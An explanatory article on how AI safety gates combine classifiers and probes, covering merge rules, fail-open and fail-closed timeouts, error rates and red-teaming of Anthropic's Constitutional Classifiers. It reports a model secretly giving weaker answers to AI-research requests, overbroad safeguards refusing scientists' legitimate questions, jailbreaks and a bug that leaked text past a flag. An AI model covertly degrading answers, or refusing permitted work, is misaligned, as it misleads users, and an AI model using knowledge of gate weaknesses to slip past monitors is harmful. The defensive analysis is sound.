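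Anthropic briefly used an action that users could not see. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 would quietly give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. After researchers and developers objected, Anthropic apologised and said flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, according to statements quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The critics had a strong case, because a user who receives a deliberately poor answer may rely on it, and can't report a false positive without knowing that a check flagged the request.

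### Four merge rules and one request

In an invented example, a novelist asks a chatbot to explain how telephone fraudsters talk people into transferring money and to write a sample call. The prompt check returns "controversial". The operator doesn't block prompts with that result, so the model starts to answer. At token 310, in the middle of the sample call, the probe's logit is 2.0, which corresponds to an 88% chance of harm. A second classifier, which reads the text of the exchange, returns a logit of −0.5, or a 38% chance of harm.

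Under an **any-flag rule**, each check has its own threshold, and one flag is enough to stop the answer. With a probe threshold of 1.5, the gate stops the novelist's answer at token 310. If the operator also counted "controversial" as a flag, the gate would block the request before the first token. The rule is easy to explain because the operator can always point to the check that caused the block. But a check that flags too readily makes the whole gate too strict, even when every other check passes the request.

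**Hard-rule overrides.** Some violations are clear enough that a fixed rule should override the classifier. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* gives the example of a service that bans contact details in posts. A language model rates each post "safe", "review" or "block", and a fixed rule checks for email addresses. The model rates a friendly product comment "safe", but the comment contains an email address, so the rule changes the verdict to "block". The software keeps the model's original verdict and reasoning next to the override, so a reviewer can see that the two verdicts differed.

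Rules can also loosen a verdict. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both relax some of their cyber safeguards for vetted customers. A rule that loosens a verdict needs more care than one that tightens it, because a mistake in the looser rule switches off a check that may have been right. No hard rule applies to the novelist's request.

**Weighted scores.** Instead of asking whether any check objects, the gate can add the scores together. Anthropic's gate uses weights of 0.55 for the probe's logit and 0.45 for the second classifier's. For the novelist's answer, that gives

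0.55 × 2.0 + 0.45 × (−0.5) = 0.875.

If the gate blocks at 1.0, an invented threshold, the answer continues, but a second logit of −0.2 instead of −0.5 would have stopped it.

The gate averages logits rather than probabilities, which gives more influence to checks with extreme scores. Suppose the probe returns a logit of 6 and the classifier returns −3. Their weighted average is 1.95, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. Averaging the two probabilities with the same weights gives 57%. Averaging logits is useful if a very high score means near-certainty, but harmful if one classifier tends to give scores that are too extreme.

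Weighting helps most when checks make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ranked recorded attacks by each classifier's score. The probe's ranking agreed less with the small external classifier's ranking than two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one external classifier also caught more harmful answers than combining two external classifiers. The team chose the best weights on the same data it used to compare the combinations, so the advantage may be smaller on new traffic. Equal weights did nearly as well, which suggests the exact values matter little.

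In a **cascade**, a check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a check that uses more. A flag from the first check escalates the exchange rather than blocking it, so the operator can set a low threshold without turning users away. In Anthropic's gate, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the weighted score determines the verdict on those exchanges. The novelist's answer reached the second classifier this way.

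If the first check costs *a* per exchange, the second costs *b*, and a share *e* of traffic goes on to the second, the average cost is

*a* + *eb*.

In an earlier Anthropic cascade, without a probe, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about a tenth of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first classifier accounts for more than three-quarters of that. Replacing the first classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute, therefore saved far more than a faster second classifier could have. The disadvantage of any cascade is that the second check never examines what the first one fails to escalate.

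The gate can also use an uncertain result from the prompt check at this point. If a result of "controversial" lowers the blocking threshold from 1.0 to 0.8, the novelist's score of 0.875 is enough to block the answer.

### When a check gives no result

Suppose the threshold stays at 1.0. The model finishes its answer at token 420, and the gate starts the final check, which times out. No check has blocked the answer, but the final one hasn't returned a result.

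Software that controls access to files and databases has the same problem. XACML, a standard from the industry consortium OASIS, sets out how a program decides whether, say, a nurse may open a patient's file. One component evaluates the rules, and another, the enforcement point, carries out the decision. The decision can be Permit, Deny, Indeterminate or NotApplicable. Indeterminate means that the first component could not evaluate the request, perhaps because of a network error or missing information. NotApplicable means that no policy covers the request.

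A gate needs the same distinctions. If its checks can return only "flagged" and "not flagged", a programmer may record a timeout as "not flagged", and the gate will treat an unchecked answer as safe. In XACML's terms, the timeout is Indeterminate, while a text classifier that receives an image should return NotApplicable. Retrying may fix a timeout, but it won't enable a text classifier to process an image.

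XACML's merge rules are called combining algorithms. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm*, a page from an access-control software vendor, summarises several. The table applies four of them to the novelist's answer, treating the prompt check and the weighted score as Permit. The middle column shows the result if the final check had returned Deny.

| Algorithm | Final check returns Deny | Final check times out |
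|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable | Permit | Permit |

Deny-overrides and permit-unless-deny both block the answer if any check flags it, but only permit-unless-deny treats a missing result as a pass. First-applicable uses the first definite decision in order, here the prompt check's, and ignores everything after it.

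Deny-unless-permit is dangerous in a gate, although it sounds like the strictest of the four rules. It denies a request only if no check permits it, so a pass from the prompt check overrides any objection to the answer. The rule makes sense for file access, where a Permit means that someone has granted a right, but a pass from a classifier means only that it detected no problem.

XACML also tracks what a missing result could have been. OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0* uses Indeterminate{P}, Indeterminate{D} and Indeterminate{DP} for a result that could have been a Permit, a Deny or either. Under deny-overrides, a missing result that could only have been a Permit doesn't block a request that another rule permits. By the same logic, a timeout in a check that only sorts traffic by topic shouldn't affect the user, and once one check has blocked an answer,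 the gate doesn't need to wait for the others.

If the decision is still Indeterminate, the enforcement point falls back on a fixed bias. A deny-biased enforcement point refuses access, which is XACML's version of failing closed, and a permit-biased one fails open. The same bias applies when the enforcement point can't carry out a condition attached to a decision. Redaction is such a condition, because the gate permits the answer only if the name is masked. Amazon's asynchronous streaming mode can't mask text, so a gate that uses it must either deliver the name or withhold the answer.

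The novelist's request can therefore end in different ways, although every check returned the same result each time.

| Merge rule | Missing final check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag blocks, probe threshold 1.5 | Irrelevant | The answer stops at token 310 |
| Weighted score, threshold 0.8 after a doubtful prompt | Irrelevant | The answer stops at token 310 |
| Weighted score, threshold 1.0 | Fail open | The user gets all 420 tokens |
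| Weighted score, threshold 1.0 | Fail closed | The gate withholds the answer |

The last outcome requires the service to have held back the whole answer. If it holds back only the latest 25 tokens, the novelist has already received 395 of the 420, and failing closed withholds only the end of the sample call.

Timeouts can also leave a weighted score with a missing number, and the default value a programmer picks for it can determine whether the gate fails open or closed, even if nobody has chosen a policy. Suppose the second classifier had failed at token 310. If the program replaces the missing logit with zero, the score is 1.1 and the gate blocks the answer. If it uses the probe alone, the score is 2.0 and the gate also blocks the answer. If it fills in −4, a typical value for harmless text, the score is −0.7 and the answer continues.

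### Choosing between fail open and fail closed

If a service gets 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its final check times out once in a thousand requests, a gate that fails closed withholds about 10,000 answers a day, nearly all harmless. A gate that fails open lets about one harmful request through without the final check every ten days. By the earlier cost formula, failing closed on an average request is worthwhile only if a missed harmful answer is about 100,000 times as bad as a withheld harmless one. That may be true of help with a biological weapon, but it is hardly true of rude language.

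The calculation assumes that timeouts are unrelated to content. Long or complicated requests may well time out more often, and if harmful requests are common among them, failing open lets through more harmful requests than we would expect from the average. Failures also come in groups. In a one-hour outage, about 417,000 requests would lack a final check, and a gate that fails closed would shut the service down for that hour.

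An operator can choose whether to fail open or closed for each request, using the evidence from the other checks. Most requests have a harmless prompt and low scores throughout, and failing open on them is reasonable for all but the gravest harms. The novelist's request has a doubtful prompt and a merged score of 0.875, nominally a 71% chance of harm. The gate should hold that answer and run the check again, or use a faster backup check. If neither gives a result, it should fail closed.

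Agents need a stricter policy because some of their actions can't be undone. OpenAI tells developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review each proposed tool call before it runs and to "fail closed when review is unavailable".

### How the errors add up

Adding checks under the any-flag-blocks rule trades one kind of mistake for the other. Suppose three checks each flag 0.1% of harmless requests. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a harmless request is

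1 − 0.999³ ≈ 0.3%.

The false positive rate has tripled. In return, the gate misses fewer harmful requests, since all three checks have to miss one for it to get through. If they miss 20%, 15% and 25% separately, the combined miss rate is

0.20 × 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.75%.

This second figure depends heavily on the checks failing independently. If the same unusual cases get past every check, the gate still misses 15%, the same as its best check alone, and the other two add only false positives. Classifiers trained on similar data are likely to miss the same cases. The operator can measure the combined miss rate by running all the checks on the same labelled harmful requests and counting how many get past every check, instead of multiplying the separate rates.

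Even with the optimistic figures, most flags would be wrong when harm is rare. If 100 of 10 million requests were harmful, the gate would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 29,970 others, so only about one flag in 300 would be correct. In theory, requiring the checks to agree would greatly increase that share.

| Rule | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Flags that are correct |
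|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any one of three checks | 29,970 | 99 | 0.33% |
| At least two | 30 | 90 | 75% |
| All three | 0 | 51 | Nearly all |

The figure of 30 false positives for the two-out-of-three rule also assumes that the checks make mistakes independently. Suppose each check wrongly flags 10,000 requests, and 1,000 of these are the same for all three. The rule would then flag about 1,024 harmless requests, and only 8% of its flags would be correct. That is still far better than 0.33%, but the rule misses nine more harmful requests.

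A strict cascade, in which both checks have to flag an exchange, behaves like the rule that requires all checks to agree. If the first check fails to escalate 5% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 15% of those it receives, the cascade misses

1 − 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 19%.

The first check's threshold therefore has to be low enough that the check escalates nearly everything harmful, even if most of what it escalates is harmless.

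These figures also help to explain the appeal of rerouting. If nearly all flagged users are harmless, it matters a great deal that a slightly weaker answer hurts them much less than no answer. In the earlier example, where a missed harmful answer was nine times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold was a 10% chance of harm. If rerouting a harmless user does only a tenth as much damage as blocking them, and rerouting prevents harm equally well, the threshold falls to about 1%. Anthropic calls the safeguards on Fable 5 "intentionally broad", which would be hard to defend if every flag led to a block.

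### Does "review" count as a block?

False positive and miss rates are defined for gates that either flag a request or don't. If a gate has a third outcome, such as human review, its rates for the same run can be very different depending on how the testers count that outcome.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) show how large the difference can be in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. They audited their own gate, CASCADE, which screens text for hidden or hostile instructions before it reaches a model that uses tools. The paper first appeared in April 2026, and the current version replaces its earlier results with runs from 29 August.

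CASCADE combines fixed rules with a score for how closely a text resembles known examples. According to its documentation, it blocks a text if the merged score is 0.49 or more, sends it to a person if the score is between 0.36 and 0.49, and otherwise allows it. A rule with high confidence can also raise a text to "review". An optional step uses a language model on the same computer to examine some of the doubtful texts, and it can change "review" to "block". The audit used 5,000 texts, 3,479 of them malicious.

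| Texts | Language model | Allowed | Sent to review | Blocked |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | Off | 182 | 3,269 | 28 |
| Malicious | On | 182 | 1,826 | 1,471 |
| Harmless | Off | 1,343 | 155 | 23 |
| Harmless | On | 1,343 | 106 | 72 |

With the language model off, the gate catches 94.77% of malicious texts if "review" counts as a block, with a false positive rate of 11.70%. If only real blocks count, it catches 0.80%, with a false positive rate of 1.51%. Quoting the 94.77% with the 1.51% would misrepresent the gate, because the two figures come from different ways of counting.

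An operator can't work out from either way of counting how many attacks would succeed, because that depends on the reviewers. If the reviewers rejected 90% of the malicious texts and 5% of the harmless ones they received, the gate and reviewers together would stop about 85% of all malicious texts and 2% of all harmless ones.

The reviewers would also have a lot to read. CASCADE sent them 68.5% of the test texts, partly because most of the test set was malicious. It sent them about 10% of the harmless texts. At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would need about 102,000 reviews a day, or 3,400 hours of work at two minutes each.

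Turning the language model on cuts the share of texts that go to reviewers to 38.6%. If "review" counts as a block, the gate's accuracy doesn't change, because moving a text from "review" to "block" doesn't affect the count. The model took about 2.5 seconds per text. Its suggested action was "allow" for 93 texts, but the merge rule allowed none of them. The model had rated 90 of the 93 as not malicious. Accepting those 90 ratings would have removed 57 false positives but let through 33 malicious texts. That might be a good trade for a customer-service chatbot but a bad one for an agent with access to bank accounts.

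The individual decision records also showed that the gate did not follow its documented merge rule. With the language model off, it blocked 51 texts. Twenty-four of these were among the first 48 texts, during a warm-up period in which the software used different thresholds. Twelve malicious texts that it blocked during warm-up appeared again later, and it sent those copies to review. The other 27 blocks came from a check meant for the model's output, which the software ran on the first 100 characters of the input. This check reacted to words such as "password", and 23 of the 27 texts were harmless, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password. The low false positive rate of 1.51% therefore reflects a misplaced word filter, not the score that was supposed to decide. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could not check that score directly because the software never logged it.

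Even the 94.77% probably overstates how well the gate works. About two-thirds of the test texts consist of another text inside one of five standard wrappers, and the wrapper alone reveals whether the text is malicious. On distinct texts without wrappers, the gate flagged 85.84% of the malicious ones and 21.13% of the harmless ones, counting "review" as a block. The thresholds also came from work on the same collection, so the gate could do worse on new text.

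Rerouting can create the same kind of ambiguity. Testers might count a rerouted request as blocked because the first model didn't finish its answer, or as allowed because the user still received an answer. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, supports Anthropic's fallback models in its testing software, so a test of one model can include answers from another. Testers can avoid the problem by reporting how many harmful and how many harmless requests ended in each action, which lets readers apply their own definition of a block.

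## How well a complete gate has performed

Anthropic has published results for four successive versions of one complete gate, Constitutional Classifiers, so readers can see what each design change achieved. The gate protects Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each version, Anthropic reports how many serious failures paid attackers found, how much computation the gate used and how often it refused requests in ordinary traffic.

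### Two classifiers and a written list

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the original design, which has one classifier for the prompt and another that scores the answer after every token. Training starts from a "constitution", a written list of allowed content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers for each item, and the team trains the classifiers on them. Without training examples for the allowed items, the classifiers stopped far fewer attacks at thresholds that kept false positives acceptable.

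The team measured what each part of the gate contributed, using a sample of prompts that attackers had written.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| None | 16% |
| The model's trained refusals | 14% |
| Trained refusals and the prompt classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusals and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The gate provided most of the protection in this test. The attackers designed their prompts to get past the model's refusals as well, so the test probably understates how much those refusals help against ordinary harmful requests.

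The two headline results in the 2025 paper come from different gates. The first gate was a prototype, which an estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking. None of them found a method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for use in a product. The second was a later gate that covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5% and refused only 0.38% more of the traffic than the model did alone, but human attackers did not test it in the same way.

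### What counted as a serious failure

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Anthropic recruited red-teamers through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for security flaws. To compare the four versions, Anthropic gave the red-teamers eight questions about weapons and asked for a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round.

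Language models graded the answers. For each question, they first listed the key points in an answer from a model without safeguards. An answer that a red-teamer obtained counted as a success if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded answer. A jailbreak that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability, and one that succeeded on all eight counted as universal.

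The test requires so many answers because one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of 50 steps, all of which have to succeed. They assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. If the gate lets through detailed answers for 60% of the steps and partial answers for the rest, the chance of completing a step is

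0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

The chance of completing all 50 steps is then 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%, compared with 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, without a gate. A real novice could ask again after a failed step, so the true reduction would be smaller. The team offers this calculation only as an illustration.

The grading probably overstates how useful the successful answers were. In the first exercise, Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring answers were long and full of loosely related detail. Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. These results differ widely, so another jailbreak might weaken the model less.

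### From separate classifiers to a probe and a classifier

Further testing of the original design found jailbreaks in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with its prompt.

The exchange classifier first reads the prompt alone, then rereads the conversation as each batch of new tokens arrives, so it replaces both the prompt check and the streaming monitor. Caching avoids reprocessing the whole text each time. The team used the same type of classifier it already used for prompts and gave it no special training, so the improvement came from what the classifier could read.

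The third version put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the larger one to form a cascade. The fourth replaced the smaller classifier with a probe. The table gives the results for all four, with the amount of computing used by the first version set to 100.

| Gate | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Relative cost | Production refusal rate |
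|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the original gate because a larger model processed every answer. The cascade version then reduced compute by a factor of 5.4, but a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient second classifier, leaving a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade and the other changes. The probe reduced compute by another factor of eight.

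Anthropic ran the final version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which a gate records its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of requests to the second classifier, and the gate flagged 0.05% of all requests, so more than 99% of escalated requests passed.

The probe and the second classifier complement each other because the probe uses the model's activations and the classifier uses the text. On recorded attacks, the two together missed fewer harmful answers than the classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation. Anthropic says attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output. That is plausible, but the only direct test was the red-teaming of the whole gate, which can't separate the probe's contribution from the classifier's.

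### How much better is the final gate?

The final gate has the lowest vulnerability rate in the table, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the first gate's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and a simple Poisson model gives a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the exchange classifier's rate, that chance would be about 48%. The table therefore gives almost no evidence that the last two changes made the gate harder to break. There is better evidence that the three later gates are harder to break than the first, because together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first gate's rate.

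Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the final gate's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery for any other version. That comparison favours the final gate because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the gates are equally strong.

The gates also protected different models. The first guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Opus 4, and the last guarded Sonnet 4.5. If a newer model refuses more requests on its own, its gate looks more effective than it is. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference, because the 2025 tests showed the classifiers provided most of the protection. But those tests used an older model, and trained refusals may have improved since.

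The rules of the red-teaming changed too. For the last two versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old ones for practice and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped the red-teamers, which makes the low rates more impressive. But Anthropic also paid less for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions, so someone with a jailbreak that worked on six, enough to count as a high-risk vulnerability, had less reason to report it.

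The most important qualification is that experts outside the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, though no participant in the programme did. The experts used automated tools and substantial effort, and their work is mentioned in a footnote but not included in the table. One group found no universal jailbreak for the final gate in 1,736 hours of work, but a better-equipped group might have. Cunningham and colleagues thank UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking "various versions" of the gate, but don't report those results separately.

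All these figures come from Anthropic, which built the gates, chose the questions and ran the grading. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues was peer-reviewed for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but reviewers don't repeat months of red-teaming. The compute figures are the most convincing, because the savings are very large and follow from the design. The final gate may well also be the most robust, but a few more vulnerabilities could have reversed the ranking.

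### Why the refusal rates differ between the papers

Anthropic says the final gate cut the refusal rate for harmless requests by 87% compared with the original. That figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But the later table gives the original design a rate of 0.073%, which would make the reduction 32%.

Both figures for the original design can be correct, because they describe different classifiers. Sharma and colleagues got the 0.38% by running a gate that covered only chemical weapons on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, where it refused about 19 additional conversations. The 0.073% comes from a version that Anthropic built later for all four kinds of weapon. The team set the later version's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, while the limits for the earlier one were looser, at up to 5% for single-message requests. The earlier figure is also a percentage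 of conversations, while the later one is a percentage of queries. A conversation can contain many queries, and one flag is enough for the whole conversation to count.

The 32% is the fairer measure of progress, since it compares two gates from the same project with a similar purpose. In the table, the final gate refused slightly more requests than the two versions before it. Anthropic seems to have accepted a few more refusals to get a gate that needs much less compute, which is reasonable at these rates. The 0.05% also includes any harmful requests that the gate correctly flagged, so the share of harmless requests it refused must be slightly lower.

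### Harmless questions from scientists

A low average refusal rate can hide a high one for a small group of users. Suppose one request in 200 comes from a working chemist or biologist, and all of a gate's flags are false positives on these requests. If the gate flags 0.05% of all requests, it refuses 10% of the scientists' requests.

In the 2025 results, the chemical-weapons gate's false positive rates were uneven across three sets of harmless chemistry questions, as the table shows.

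| Harmless requests | False positives |
|---|---:|
| MMLU chemistry, mostly textbook questions | 1.50% |
| Conversations about chemistry with a chatbot | 3.4% |
| GPQA chemistry, graduate-level questions | 26.05% |

The figure for the conversations excludes another 3.6% that the model itself refused. The same gate added only 0.38% to refusals on general traffic, so it hardly affected most users but hindered chemists asking difficult questions. Larger classifiers wrongly flagged fewer harmless questions while catching the same share of attacks, which suggests that the smaller ones were too weak at chemistry to recognise those questions as harmless.

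Cunningham and colleagues give no comparable figures for the final gate. The second classifier should correct some of the probe's mistakes on scientific requests, but the probe's score has slightly more than half the weight in the merged verdict.

### Wider safety margins in 2026

Anthropic made its safeguards much broader when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that about 5% of a typical user's requests triggered them, a hundred times the flag rate of the 2025 gate. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Fable's safeguards also cover cybersecurity and AI development, and a flag usually sends the request to another model instead of blocking it.

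Mowshowitz called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad but defended the decision. He argued that without the safeguards, Anthropic would not have released Fable at all, and users would have had the weaker Opus model for every request. This is a good argument for users who rarely trigger the safeguards, but it is much less convincing for a virologist, who may get Opus for nearly every question that matters to her work.

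In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that they now affected about 85% fewer biology requests. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind the classifier with advice from experts, then retrained it and checked that it still identified harmful content. Fable 5 could now answer more questions about symptoms and laboratory results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

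If the reduction in testing holds for ordinary traffic, Anthropic is now willing to let Fable answer roughly 85 of every 100 requests that were previously rerouted. Part of the improvement therefore comes from a change of policy, and the reduction may overstate how much the classifier's accuracy has improved. Anthropic expects some false positives to remain because the classifier is designed to flag low-risk requests that are close to forbidden ones.

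The latest results come from system cards, the reports that developers publish on the testing of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are built on the same model. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Because the new model is better at cyberattacks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless work. These classifiers still produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are more likely to flag a request than Opus 5's. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5's classifiers are triggered 85% less often than Fable's, partly because they let users analyse source code.

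Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports cyber safeguards about as robust as those on Fable 5.1, again with a temporarily wider margin. In tests as an agent without the production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often, so the production safeguards have more of them to block. Organisations can apply for verified access if the safeguards impede their biological research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

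Both cards state that Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how hard the testers looked. It is also a different measure from the vulnerability rate in the 2025 comparison.

### When a check isn't running

A gate's measured accuracy applies only to traffic that passes through it, so better classifiers make no difference to exchanges for which they are switched off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

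A gate can also reach the right verdict and fail to enforce it. During the first red-teaming exercise, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The cause was a programming error that let the service deliver up to 128 more tokens, nearly a hundred words, after the answer classifier had flagged the text. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a classifier failure, which is fair in a study of classifiers, but the harmful text would still have reached a user.

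Tests therefore need to cover the complete service, from the user's request to the text on the screen. If operators regularly sent harmless test requests that a check is certain to flag through every route to the model, they would discover a disabled classifier within hours. Cunningham and colleagues also recommend end-to-end testing, because bugs in the surrounding software can be as useful to an attacker as a weakness in the classifier.

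### Is a perfect guard possible?

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a preprint dated 5 November 2026, Amer, Kinczel and Long argue that a perfect guard is impossible for some policies. They define a guard as a program that receives a prompt and an answer and either blocks the answer or passes it. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden answer and passes every permitted one.

Their main theorem states that if a model can produce every possible finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any text and, after a finite number of steps, correctly report whether the policy forbids it. For example, a ban on a list of phrases is decidable because a program can search the text for them.

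An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard, which proves one half of the claim. For the other half, suppose that a perfect guard exists. A program can then decide whether the policy forbids a given text by searching for a prompt that leads the model to produce it, and running the guard on the prompt and the text. The search always ends because the model can produce every text, and the answer is correct because the guard's verdict is always right.

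If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could in principle list them with the correct verdicts and make the guard perfect, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

A ban on programs that would ever delete a user's files is undecidable. For any program, someone could write a second one that runs the first and deletes the files once it finishes. The second program breaks the ban exactly when the first one stops. A perfect guard could therefore tell whether any program will stop, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

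The theorem is sound but has less bearing on deployed gates than its title suggests. Real services limit the length of an answer, so the number of possible answers is finite, and a perfect guard exists in principle as an enormous table of verdicts. Nobody could build that table, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem also doesn't automatically apply to a ban on help with biological weapons. Someone would first have to define that policy precisely enough to settle every case, and then show that it is undecidable.

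The theorem also sets no minimum error rate, because infinitely many mistakes can all fall on texts that almost never occur. For any policy and pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks as small a share of the traffic as the operator likes, but the theorem gives no practical way to build it.

A low average error rate is not enough against an attacker, who looks for the exceptions. Amer and colleagues express this with a simple bound. If attackers make a share *α* of requests, get a forbidden answer past the guard with probability *σ*, and cause a loss of at least *λ* each time they succeed, the expected loss per request is at least

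*ασλ*.

If one request in a million is an attack, 10% of attacks succeed, and each success causes a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $1 per request, even if the guard never makes a mistake on ordinary traffic. The operator must measure the success rate, *σ*, by red-teaming, because ordinary traffic contains too few attacks to estimate it.

Amer and colleagues recommend writing a policy as a tolerated error rate for a stated use and kind of attacker, because nobody can guarantee in general that a system will never produce harmful text. They also note that perfect enforcement is possible if an operator can list the forbidden actions, and can observe and stop any action before an agent takes it. A simple monitor can then block exactly the forbidden actions, such as deleting files, without predicting what the agent's program will do. But if the harm lies in the content of a file the agent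 writes, the monitor has to classify text, and the theorem's limits apply again.

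## What the record of each request must contain

An investigator can't settle a dispute about a single request with error rates, because they describe how a gate performs over many requests. If the novelist complains that the answer broke off in the middle of the sample call, the investigator has to work from the request record, which contains only the fields the gate's designers chose to store.

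*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers rules that a program can check against a log, such as "this tool requires the user's prior approval". A check has three possible outcomes: the system complied, it broke the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough to decide. If a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, the outcome is always the third, however many entries there are. The paper admits that this is not a deep result, but it matters because nobody can add the missing field after an incident.

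If an operator promises that users will receive no part of an answer that doesn't pass the final check, the record of each request must contain that check's result and the position of the last token released, so that the promise can be tested. The result alone doesn't show whether part of a failed answer reached the user.

### Fields and the questions they answer

According to *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), a third party should be able to use the log to determine later which policy applied, whether the guardrail ran, and which person or service was responsible for the decision. The table breaks these requirements down into fields.

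| Field | Question that has no answer without it |
|---|---|
| IDs of the request, its session and any parent request | Did earlier messages or another agent lead to this request? |
| User or service account, with its permissions | Who made the request, and did they have the right to? |
| Timestamps and sequence numbers | Did the text go out before or after the check finished? |
| Prompt, answer and tool arguments, or a protected reference to them | What did the gate examine? |
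| Versions of the model and each classifier | Which software produced these scores? |
| Versions of the policy, thresholds and merge rule | Why did these scores lead to this verdict? |
| Raw scores | Was the decision close? |
| Status of every check, including skips and time-outs | Did the check find nothing, or did it never run? |
| Token position of each flag | How much had the model written when the gate reacted? |
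| Rule that decided | Did a check or a default setting determine the verdict? |
| Intended action | What did the gate try to do? |
| Actual action and last token released | What did the user or tool receive? |
| Fallback model | Which model wrote the answer? |
| Human override | Who changed the verdict, and why? |

### Linking requests and ordering events

Each record needs a session ID, because a request may make sense only alongside others. Some of the attacks that got through Ahmed and colleagues' gate ran over several turns. Without session IDs, an investigator would find a handful of seemingly unrelated messages, some of which would probably look innocent.

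When agents pass tasks to one another, the record needs longer chains of IDs. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent hands a task to a second, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log contains only the call, an investigator can identify the second agent but not the first, which started the task. Each entry therefore needs the ID of the request that caused it. When several organisations run the agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the coordinating software responsible for keeping the agents' logs consistent.

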